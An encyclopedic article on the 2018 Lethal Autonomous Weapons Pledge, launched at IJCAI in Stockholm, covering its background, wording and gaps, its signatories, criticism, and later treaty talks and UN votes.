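# The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge and the Stockholm AI Conferences

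## What was the Stockholm meeting, and why were autonomous weapons an issue there?

The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge is a public promise by AI researchers, companies and other organisations to have no part in making, trading or using weapons that kill people without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised it. FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the oldest conferences in the field. IJCAI was part of a larger gathering that month.

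### The Federated AI Meeting

Most specialities in AI research hold their own conferences. In 2018, five AI conferences met together in Stockholm as the Federated AI Meeting (FAIM), held at the Stockholmsmässan convention centre on 9–19 July (IJCAI, 2018). The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers systems that learn from data. IJCAI covers the whole of AI, and that year it merged for the first time with the European Conference on AI to form IJCAI-ECAI. AAMAS (Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems) covers programs and robots that act on their own and interact with one another. The two smaller conferences were ICCBR, on solving new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones, and SoCS, on searching very large sets of possible solutions.

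| Conference | Dates, July 2018 | Papers submitted | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 10–15 | 2,473 | 621 |
| AAMAS (full papers) | 10–15 | 743 | 190 |
| IJCAI-ECAI | 13–19 | 3,470 | 710 |

The organisers published the IJCAI-ECAI and AAMAS figures in IJCAI's *Preface* (2018) and AAMAS's *Chairs' Welcome* (2018). The ICML figures come from a third party, Paper Digest, in its *ICML 2018 Highlights* (2018). IJCAI's total was a record, 37% higher than the year before.

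The pledge was an IJCAI event, not an ICML one. ICML ended with a day of workshops on Sunday 15 July, and Tegmark's talk was scheduled at IJCAI for 14:00 on Wednesday 18 July. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), FLI's press release, lists two of IJCAI's organisers that year among the signatories, the European Association for AI (EurAI) and the Swedish AI Society.

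Conn also wrote that IJCAI "draws over 5,000 of the world's leading AI researchers", a number that fits the whole federated meeting but is too high for IJCAI alone. In IJCAI's press release of 4 June, *World leading Artificial Intelligence researchers discuss future of AI* (2018), the organisers expected more than 5,000 people at IJCAI and its sister conferences combined. Synced's *IJCAI 2018 Kicks Off DeepMind AlphaGo Wins Marvin Minsky Medal* (2018), published on the opening day, put attendance at IJCAI itself, where Tegmark spoke, at a record 2,500, about half of FLI's number. Gams (2018), in the journal editorial *IJCAI 2018*, estimated around 7,000 participants across all the conferences. None of these figures is an audited count of registrations.

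IJCAI-ECAI, AAMAS and ICML held a joint programme of more than sixty workshops over 13–15 July instead of running separate ones. In their call for proposals, the IJCAI organisers said they would favour topics with an audience in several of the communities. IJCAI's *Social Program* lists a common reception for all five conferences on the evening of 15 July at Skansen, Stockholm's open-air museum. According to ICML's *FAIM Federated Ticket Information*, a ticket to ICML's main conference also gave access to AAMAS and the Friday workshops, and a workshop ticket gave access to all the weekend's workshops, but neither included IJCAI's main sessions. Gams recalled a single fee for everything, which does not match those rules.

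Machine learning was growing quickly, and companies were doing much of the work. AI Index (2018) put ICML's attendance at 6.8 times its 2012 level, while conferences on symbolic reasoning, an older approach to AI based on explicit rules and logic, had hardly grown. Google and its sister company DeepMind together had authors on 82 ICML papers, more than 13% of the total, according to Tencent Cloud's *机器学习顶会 ICML 2018 开始了* (2018). Synced reported that 46% of IJCAI submissions came from Chinese researchers, and that the conference's first Marvin Minsky Medal went to the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players. DeepMind signed the pledge the same week.

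Both of ICML's best papers were about methods that fail to do what their designers hope. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a system misreads them. Attackers usually find the right alteration by following the gradient, a measure of how the system's output responds to small changes in its input. Seven of the nine recent defences they examined worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. The three researchers got around this, breaking six of the seven completely and one in part. In 2020 Carlini and other colleagues got around thirteen newer defences. In the other winning paper, Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled lending under rules meant to treat two groups fairly. They showed that such a rule can hurt the group it is supposed to help, because borrowers who receive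 loans they cannot repay end up with worse credit scores. Their model predicted effects only one step ahead, and later researchers built simulations to follow them over many rounds.

The programme also included a fair amount of ethics. The joint workshops included a three-day series on fairness, interpretability and explainability, a session on deep learning in safety-critical engineering, and a day on privacy that closed with a panel on ethics and regulation, according to FAIM's *Privacy in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. IJCAI offered a tutorial on machine ethics and a lecture by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon on whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. But no workshop or tutorial had weapons in its title, and even Tegmark's lecture had a broader subject, "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence". According to one attendee's notes, *Impressions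 and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), Tegmark argued that people can steer AI better if they understand how neural networks reach their answers, and described a safety research programme that Elon Musk had funded. The weapons issue came to Stockholm instead through a campaign that had already used IJCAI as a platform twice.

### The weapons, the campaigners and the treaty

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on the attack. Conn defined it as a weapon for which no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. Conn excluded present-day drones because people control them. Conn also excluded systems that only defend against other weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

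This definition depends on who makes the decision, not on how much AI is involved. Software that picks out possible targets in hours of video, or ranks them for an officer to approve, is not a lethal autonomous weapon so long as the officer makes the decision, even if the officer approves nearly everything on the list. A company could therefore avoid lethal autonomous weapons and still do a good deal of military targeting work. Governments had not agreed on a definition of their own by 2018.

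FLI dates from 2014. Fortune (2018) listed Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda as board members. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had also been pressing for a ban since April 2013. FLI's particular strength was its reach among AI researchers, whose endorsement mattered on a question about their own technology.

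States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its members restrict or prohibit particular weapons through separate protocols, usually because the weapons cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Campaigners' favorite precedent was the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used them widely. CCW members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and in December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue them formally. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

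### Two open letters

On 28 July 2015, at IJCAI in Buenos Aires, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter that FLI had helped to organise. Its signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it at release, according to Tegmark (2015), *Open letter on AI weapons*. Fourteen signatories were current or former presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Stephen Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it.

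Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argues that autonomous weapons would spread easily because, unlike nuclear weapons, they do not need rare and expensive materials. It predicts that once one major power developed them, the others would follow, mass production would make them cheap, and they would reach the black market and from there terrorists and dictators. The signatories expected such weapons to become feasible "within years, not decades". They conceded that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines, but argued that this would also lower the threshold for going to war. They also worried that AI weapons would discredit the whole field, and pointed to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

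The comparison with chemistry and biology is fair on scientists' attitudes but weaker on enforcement. Much of what an autonomous weapon needs, such as software for recognising objects and steering a small aircraft, has ordinary civilian uses, and the low cost that alarmed the signatories would also make a ban hard to police. The letter contains no proposal for verification.

Two years later, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which Walsh released at the opening of IJCAI in Melbourne on 21 August. They included Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and James Chow of the Chinese robot maker UBTECH. The expert group was due to meet for the first time that day, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions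 to the UN. The founders urged governments to double their efforts at the next meeting, in November, and to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

This request was vaguer than the one from Buenos Aires because it did not include the word "ban". But its signatories ran companies whose products could end up in such weapons, and they said so in their opening sentence. Both letters were appeals to governments, and neither group of signatories committed to doing anything themselves.

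### KAIST and Google

In the first half of 2018 the debate turned to the work of researchers and companies. In February KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, opened a research centre for AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In early April Walsh organised a letter in which more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that KAIST had no intention of working on lethal autonomous weapons, and the signatories called off the boycott within a week.

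The scientists quickly got the assurance they asked for and gave up almost nothing to get it. It is harder to tell whether they changed any research, because Shin maintained that the centre had never planned such weapons. The centre stayed open, but the episode gave campaigners an example of scientists using their cooperation as leverage without waiting for a treaty.

The larger dispute was at Google. In 2017 the US Department of Defense had started Project Maven, a programme to apply machine learning to its surveillance drone video so that analysts would not have to watch all of it. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying AI for the project. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google withdraw and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology", and several employees resigned. In early June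 Google's managers told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019.

Maven's software marked objects in video, and people decided what to do about them, so it was not a lethal autonomous weapon under FLI's definition. The protesters objected that their work might help the military kill at all, whether or not a person made the decision. Their demand would therefore have ruled out far more than a promise limited to autonomous weapons.

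On 7 June 2018 Pichai published *AI at Google: our principles*, which listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This covered weapons with a human in control as well as autonomous ones, and so went further than the later pledge. But the words "principal purpose" and "directly" left room for systems that help an army find or follow people without being weapons themselves. Google also excluded surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, without specifying the norms. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles were company policy, which Google could change on its own, and in 2025 it removed the passage on weapons.

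### The treaty talks after April 2018

By the time of the Stockholm meeting, the expert group had met twice, in November 2017 and April 2018. Austria, Colombia and Djibouti came out in favour of a ban at the April meeting. According to Conn's press release, twenty-six countries, including China, supported "some type of ban". China's delegates had backed a ban only on using fully autonomous weapons, not on developing or producing them, so a state could accept it and keep its research programme.

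Most of the other supporters were unlikely to build such weapons soon. Several of the states best placed to do so, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel, opposed a pre-emptive ban and considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to keep the group from negotiating a treaty. Its next session was due at the end of August, six weeks after Tegmark's talk. Conn wrote that the signatories hoped their commitment would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement.

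## What does the pledge say, and who signed it?

The pledge is about 250 words long. Most of it is argument, and the promise takes up one sentence near the end. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* reproduced the text in the month of the launch. The wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is still the same, so everyone who has signed since then has made the same promise.

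### The argument

The signatories expect armed forces to use AI more and more, and they do not object to this in general. They call for a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable uses, and they reject one use in all circumstances: "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". This rule applies even if the machine would make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

The signatories' moral argument is about blame. After an unlawful killing, a court can ask what the soldier who fired knew and intended, but it cannot put a machine on trial. If a machine picked the victim, the blame falls either on people who did not make that choice, such as the commander or the programmer, or on nobody, and the signatories find both outcomes unacceptable. The argument does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. But it assumes that a commander who sends out such a weapon has not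 really decided to kill the people it finds, and someone who holds the commander fully responsible will not think the blame is missing or misplaced.

Toby Walsh, the other main organiser, put the moral point differently in Conn's press release, saying that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies. Because this claim is about what machines are capable of, better machines could weaken it, but they would not weaken the argument from blame.

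The signatories also call lethal autonomous weapons "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". At present, killing someone usually takes effort, puts the attacker at some risk, and leaves some evidence of who was responsible. The signatories expect autonomous weapons to remove all these restraints. They worry most about weapons linked to surveillance and data systems, presumably because a government could then find and kill chosen people, or everyone in a certain group, without needing many willing soldiers.

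The signatories also warn that one group acting alone could start an arms race, which the world has neither the technical tools nor the institutions to manage. They conclude that governments should make it a high priority to stigmatise and prevent such a race. This conclusion is in some tension with the warning, because a world without the tools to manage an arms race would also struggle to check that states were obeying a ban, so a lot depends on stigma.

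Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories, thought that stigma could work. Common Dreams (2018) quoted Bengio's comparison with land mines. The United States never joined the treaty against them, but American companies stopped making them anyway, which Bengio credited to the treaty and public shaming. The precedent is encouraging but not a close match, since the campaigners against land mines had a treaty and the signatories in Stockholm did not. Max Tegmark preferred a comparison with biological weapons and wanted governments to deal with AI weapons "in the same way". Yet the pledge that Tegmark announced describes lethal autonomous weapons as "quite different" from nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The two positions are compatible if Tegmark meant that both kinds of weapon deserve the same disgust, but a way of controlling one may not suit the other.

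### The promise and its gaps

The signatories then call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against lethal autonomous weapons. This is looser than demanding a ban, because a norm need not be legally binding. Below the pledge, FLI lists countries that have endorsed a ban and notes that they did so independently of the pledge. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) listed 26 of them on launch day. FLI later added El Salvador, Jordan, Morocco and Namibia, for a total of 30.

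Because such laws do not yet exist, the signatories promise that they will "neither participate in nor support" any effort to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. They end by asking companies, organisations, leaders and other individuals to join them.

The four activities cover a weapon from development to use. An engineer who writes its targeting software participates in development, a broker who sells it participates in trade, and an officer who launches it participates in use. "Support" extends the promise to less direct involvement, though the text does not specify how indirect.

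In the open letters of 2015 and 2017, the signatories had asked governments to act, but in the pledge they made a commitment of their own. Tegmark called this a shift "from talk to action", and Conn described it as the first concrete action that AI leaders had taken against these weapons. Conn's description slightly overstates the change, since KAIST's president had given a similar assurance in April and Google had published its principles in June. Those commitments each covered a single institution, however, and the pledge was new in that thousands of people and organisations in many countries made an identical promise.

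The pledge binds its signatories only morally. It has no provisions for monitoring, penalties or withdrawal. A signatory who breaks the promise risks only embarrassment, and even that is likely only because the list of names is public. The signatories made the promise because governments had not passed laws against lethal autonomous weapons, but the pledge doesn't specify whether it lapses once they do.

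The pledge's most important gap is that it does not define "support". It is unclear whether Vy Capital, an investment firm that signed, would break its promise by holding shares in a company that makes one autonomous weapon among a hundred other products. University College London (UCL) also signed, and it is unclear whether it may accept research money from such a company, or whether its signature commits its academics. Nor does the pledge specify whether a developer supports autonomous weapons by selling an army a general-purpose AI model, a question that became pressing only later.

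Signatories interpreted the commitment differently. Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University, told reporters that it meant tracking later uses of her technologies and speaking out if anyone applied them to automating target recognition. According to Common Dreams, it also meant refusing to advise on or directly help with such work. Suchman was promising more than the pledge requires, since it contains no duty to track anything and automated target recognition is a broader category than lethal autonomous weapons.

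*About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) collects statements from signatories who read the same sentence in other ways. The AI company Lucid went furthest and ruled out the use of its technology for any weaponry. The Robotics Council of the Brazilian Computer Society wanted killer robots "completely banned from our planet". But another signatory asked militaries only to show restraint until people understand how the technology can fail, which implies that militaries might use it afterwards.

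### Three test cases

The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons only in passing, as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", and does not fully define them. Conn's exclusions for piloted drones and purely defensive systems are in the press release, not in the pledge itself. States have not agreed on a definition since 2018 either, according to *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

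Since then FLI has used more than one definition. Its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and apply force to targets without human control", which would include weapons that attack only objects. FLI's campaign page limits the term to weapons that identify, select and kill human targets. The second definition is closer to Conn's from 2018, which is the fairest guide to what the first signatories thought they were promising.

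A missile interceptor in automatic mode can detect an incoming missile, select it and fire before a person has time to react. Taken literally, the pledge's description covers such a system. But under Conn's exclusion, a signatory may work on it in the ordinary case, where the target is another weapon with nobody aboard. Conn did not address whether a crewed bomber also counts as just a weapon. If the system shot one down without a person's approval, it would kill the crew. Calling a system defensive is not enough to exempt it, because some defensive systems kill people. UNODA, for example, counts antipersonnel mines among defensive systems with autonomous functions.

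The crew of a remotely piloted drone watches its video from the ground, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Because a person makes the final decision, the pledge does not cover the drone, and signatories may build its airframe, cameras and autopilot. The Future of Life Institute still contrasted autonomous weapons with unmanned military drones in 2024. If the customer later installs software that lets the drone attack without its crew, the manufacturer has helped to develop something that became a lethal autonomous weapon, perhaps without knowing it. Tracking later uses, as Suchman does, would reveal this, but the pledge does not require such tracking.

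A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If its software recognises people and attacks them without anyone's approval, the pledge bars signatories from designing, building, selling or using it. The pledge does not cover a munition whose operator has to confirm each attack, even though the aircraft, the sensors and most of the software may be identical.

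Whether anyone has used such a weapon is disputed. Future of Life Institute states that autonomous weapons "have now been used on the battlefield". Stop Killer Robots wants the same treaty but is more cautious. Its *Frequently asked questions* says the campaign knows of no verified case in which a weapon chose its target, and the time and place of the attack, without human approval, but adds that numerous states are deploying precursors. The campaign's position is safer because wreckage does not usually reveal whether an operator pressed a button. For the same reason, outsiders would find it hard to catch a signatory breaking the promise.

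### The launch and the numbers

FLI's page for the pledge is dated 6 June 2018, six weeks before Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm. Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, co-organised it, according to Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons*.

FLI had collected most of the launch signatures in advance, although some reporters gave the impression that scientists had gathered at the conference to sign. Meyer reported more than 2,400 individual signatories at 12:33 Stockholm time, almost an hour and a half before Tegmark's talk was due to start.

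Conn's figures for the launch are over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. Reports agree on the individuals but not on the organisations:

| Source | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, Open Forum | 150 "companies" | more than 2,400 |
| Conn | over 160 | 2,400 |
| WHYY | more than 170 | 2,400 |

The figures most likely differ because the list was growing while people wrote about it. The two articles with the lowest figure share much of their wording and probably draw on the same early announcement. The highest figure comes from an NPR report, WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, whose writer took it from the pledge page. "Companies" is also the wrong word, because the total includes universities, learned societies and charities.

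By April 2026 the page showed 5,218 signatures, about twice the number at the launch but still far fewer than the 2015 letter, which had more than 12,700 on the day of its release by Tegmark's count. People may be slower to promise something themselves than to ask governments for it, but the two campaigns also differed in publicity, so the totals alone are not enough to explain the gap.

### The signatories

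The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* has about 260 entries in its list of signatory organisations, with Google DeepMind at the top. Major research centres on the list include the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, the Vector Institute in Toronto, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and UCL. The companies include Element AI, a Canadian start-up, and the robot makers Clearpath Robotics, Hanson Robotics and Shadow Robot Company. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, also signed, as did the national AI societies of Italy, Poland, Portugal and Canada, and EurAI, the European association to which many such societies belong.

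The organizations that signed from Sweden, the host country, were the Swedish AI Society, the drone company Everdrone AB and a few small firms such as Fermi Media AB. No Swedish university signed as an institution, but academics from Chalmers, Gothenburg, Lund, Örebro and Uppsala signed as individuals.

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, are the first three individuals on the list. Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, follow them. Many of the field's senior academics appear further down, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Andrew Barto and John Hopfield, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks. Other signatories include the computer scientist Donald Knuth, the mathematician Michael Atiyah, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the British MP Alex Sobel. One signatory is a professor at KAIST, the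 university that Walsh and others had threatened to boycott three months earlier.

Most of the largest AI companies are missing from the organisations. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and OpenAI did not sign, and neither did Huawei or Tencent. But many of their employees did:

- More than 30 people gave Google as their employer. They include Dean, the vice president Jay Yagnik and a long run of software engineers.
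- IBM's David Cox, who directed its joint AI laboratory with MIT, signed, as did a machine learning manager at Amazon and a researcher at Microsoft.
- Staff of Facebook, Huawei and Tencent's research institute are also on the list.

FLI prints each person's employer next to their name, so readers can easily mistake a personal promise for a corporate one. Dean's signature did not commit Google. DeepMind signed as a company, but the pledge does not cover a signatory's parent company, so Google remained free to do what DeepMind had renounced. Musk signed as the head of SpaceX and Tesla, but neither company is on the list. His case is less clear-cut than Dean's because a person who controls a company can hardly avoid supporting what it does.

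The big arms manufacturers, including Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Thales and Sweden's Saab, did not sign either. This limits the pledge's direct effect, since these companies are the most likely to receive an order for an autonomous weapon. A few people from the defence sector did sign, including a researcher at Thales, a scientist at FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, and Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns for the police. Axon did not sign as a company.

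Anyone could add a name through the form on the Future of Life Institute's page, which requires only the signatory's full name. Conn described the organisations at the launch as "AI-related", but the list now includes the Sisters of St. Francis, a Catholic order, as well as the solar power company Solarcentury, an architecture firm and an institute of scientific meditation. The individual signatories include a baker, a circus artist and several schoolteachers.

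Such people have every right to oppose autonomous weapons, but they give up nothing by promising not to build them. Engineers and companies that might otherwise take the work give up the most, and the total of 5,218 does not show how many of those there are. The total is also slightly inflated. Some people and at least two companies appear twice, one "organisation" is just the word "founder", and one entry lists a software engineer as a winner of the Nobel Prize in chemistry, though nobody of that name has won it. The Future of Life Institute does offer a form of verification, a link to a public statement in which the person says they signed.

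## How did critics and governments respond?

### The reception in July 2018

Technology sites covered the pledge on launch day, mostly in short, friendly articles about its famous signatories. Some reporters overstated it. CNN's *Leading AI researchers vow to not develop autonomous weapons* (McFarland, 2018) presented it as a call for a global ban, although the word "ban" does not appear in the pledge. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* merged the two lists of signatories into "more than 2,400 people at 160-plus tech companies", as if all of them had signed on behalf of an employer.

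Signatories told reporters that they wanted to prevent an arms race. In Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Jaan Tallinn also appealed to the major powers' self-interest. He argued that weapons that need few people and are hard to trace suit terrorists and rogue states best, so the powers that develop them might give away their own advantage. A government can accept this argument without sharing the signatories' ethics. But it has to believe that its own restraint would keep the technology from small groups, which is doubtful when anyone can buy hobby drones and image-recognition software.

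Pentagon spokesperson Michelle Baldanza told CNN that AI could reduce civilian casualties. She welcomed "robust dialogue" with researchers but did not comment on the pledge itself. McFarland expected development to continue regardless and thought the signatories' refusal might be "largely symbolic".

The most detailed criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had just published a book on autonomous weapons. He told The Verge, in an article reposted by MacSurfer (2018), that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy. He said that "sustained engagement from AI researchers" in explaining their worries to policymakers was missing. A month later he made a similar point to Knight (2018) in *Why AI researchers shouldn't turn their backs on the military*, saying that researchers who want change have to do more than opt out and should help officers and officials understand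 the limits of AI systems. This criticism is less fair to the organisers, who had been lobbying at the UN for years, than to the thousands of signatories who may have done nothing beyond filling in the form.

### Objections and replies

Nobody enforces the pledge, and a promise without penalties may change nothing. The Verge's reporter countered that protests against Google and KAIST earlier that year had produced results without any legal force. In both cases, though, the protesters had something the institution needed, since KAIST wanted foreign collaborators and Google wanted to keep its engineers. In 2020, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reviewed six years of activism by the AI community and attributed its successes to a coherent shared culture and the bargaining power that came from a shortage of AI talent. The pledge draws on that shared culture but makes little use of the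 bargaining power, because its signatories did not threaten to withhold their work from any named employer.

A second complaint was that the term is too vague. The Verge's reporter gave the example of a gun turret that picks out people by itself while an operator approves every shot without really checking. Scharre thought that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise. At the other end of the spectrum, at least 30 countries had human-supervised automatic defences against rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space," said Scharre, who found the press release ambiguous about it.

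The pledge can reasonably be defended as a moral statement because, even with imprecise wording, it rules out clear cases such as a drone that hunts people on its own. It does much less to restrain a company whose work is harder to classify, since the company can usually find a reading that lets it go ahead. Official policy was no clearer. Defense One described a 2012 Pentagon directive as requiring human involvement in any decision to take a life, but the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

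Critics could also say that the wrong people had made the promise, since the big arms manufacturers did not sign. But manufacturers recruit from the same laboratories as everyone else, and there is some evidence that researchers there object to such work. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2018 at ICML, held in Stockholm that year, or NeurIPS, the two largest machine learning conferences. The 524 respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to other military work, particularly logistics software. Only about 17% of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Opposition on this scale could make hiring harder and more expensive, but it could hardly make it impossible, since a weapons project needs only a few dozen willing engineers.

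The technology is also general-purpose. MIT Technology Review noted at the launch that it was already widely available and that many companies were eager for military contracts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) described systems in use on land, at sea and in the air, many of them dependent on models and tools from civilian research whose creators often did not know about the military use. The paper includes battlefield planning software, so it covers a much wider category than the pledge. Its point about civilian research still applies, since a person can keep the pledge and still have written code that a weapon uses to find its target.

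Chemists faced a similar problem because many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by prohibiting toxic chemicals according to their purpose. The pledge similarly rules out work on a kind of weapon but not on object recognition. But the convention also has inspectors who can visit a factory and compare its stocks with its declarations, and there is no equivalent for software that a soldier can install in minutes.

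The last objection is that abstaining makes things worse. In June 2018, after Google decided to leave Project Maven, CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where Scharre worked, published an essay that called such withdrawals "a great moral hazard". It argued that armies will adopt AI anyway and need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits. The essay predates the pledge and applies to it only in part, because signatories give up only one kind of weapon. They may still test military systems for safety, advise on the law or work on other military AI.

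One criticism that does apply to the pledge is that careful countries will fall behind careless ones. Scharre told Knight that American defence leaders sincerely wanted humans to stay responsible for lethal force, but had acknowledged that they might have to follow if other countries built autonomous weapons. The same reasoning can support restraint, because if every state is waiting to see who goes first, a careful state that builds them first starts the race it fears. Neither side can use the pledge to settle this, because most of its signatories live where refusing a project is safe, and a government that does not tolerate refusal loses little from the pledge.

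### The comparison with land mines

The history of land mines partly supports Yoshua Bengio's hope that stigma could work. In 1997 campaigners contacted 47 American companies that had made antipersonnel mines or parts for them, and 17 promised to stop, including the electronics company Motorola. The companies made these promises months before 122 states signed the treaty banning the mines in Ottawa that December. This is encouraging for the signatories in Stockholm because it shows that companies, including suppliers of ordinary components, can make pledges before a treaty exists.

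The differences are larger than the resemblance, though. By 1997 mines had been maiming civilians for decades, and campaigners could show the victims. The Stockholm signatories were asking people to reject a weapon that had hardly appeared. A mine is also a physical object with one use, so a company knows when it is making one, and a state can destroy its stockpile in front of witnesses. Deleting software proves little because someone may have kept a copy. Armies also gave up mines when many generals thought they could manage without them. Military planners expect autonomy to become more valuable, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

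Even the stigma against antipersonnel mines has weakened under pressure. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the treaty that bans them.

### Which governments supported a ban?

The Next Web (2018) listed the 26 states that FLI counted as backing a ban. They include Brazil, Mexico, China, the Holy See (a non-member observer at the UN) and Austria, the only European Union member on the list. None of the four states that FLI added later is a leading military power.

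China's inclusion made the list look more impressive than it was, because China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons and defined them very narrowly. Its paper for the April 2018 meeting listed five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn and evolve beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off, so even the ban on use would have allowed nearly everything that worried the pledge's signatories.

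Being on the list did not commit a state to much later on, either. China and Nicaragua were both on it, and both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024.

### Geneva and Strasbourg, 2018–2019

Governments had their first opportunity to respond six weeks after the pledge's launch, when the CCW's expert group met in Geneva at the end of August 2018. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed the proposal, which failed because the group decides by consensus. The group settled on a list of possible guiding principles and more talks. A week later, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018) warned that machines could hunt down an enemy's nuclear forces and so possibly start a nuclear war, a danger the pledge does not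 mention.

No state that opposed a treaty before July changed its position in August. This fits Scharre's prediction, but it is weak evidence about the pledge because six weeks is very little time to change a defence policy.

The clearest trace of the pledge in official politics is a European Parliament resolution of 12 September 2018, which urged the EU's governments to work towards a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The resolution cited the open letters of 2015 and 2017 and the pledge, which by then had been signed by 240 organisations and more than 3,000 individuals. The pledge may not have won any votes, as the Parliament had already called for a ban in 2014. The resolution was not binding, and defence policy remained with national governments. In 2021 the EU adopted a binding rule that bars its defence fund from paying for lethal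 autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people, but nothing connects that rule to the pledge in particular.

In November 2019 the members of the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The pledge contains a similar argument about blame, but governments and the Red Cross had been making that argument in Geneva for years, so the similarity is poor evidence that the pledge influenced the principles. The principles do not ban any weapon, and one of them is that states should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomy.

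### The General Assembly

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions do not bind anyone. From 2023 Austria and other supporters of a treaty used it to show how many states were on their side. Members vote on each disarmament resolution twice, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly:

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
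|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

Vote totals within a year differ partly because delegations miss votes. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), with 26 members not voting. The committee figures for that year come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

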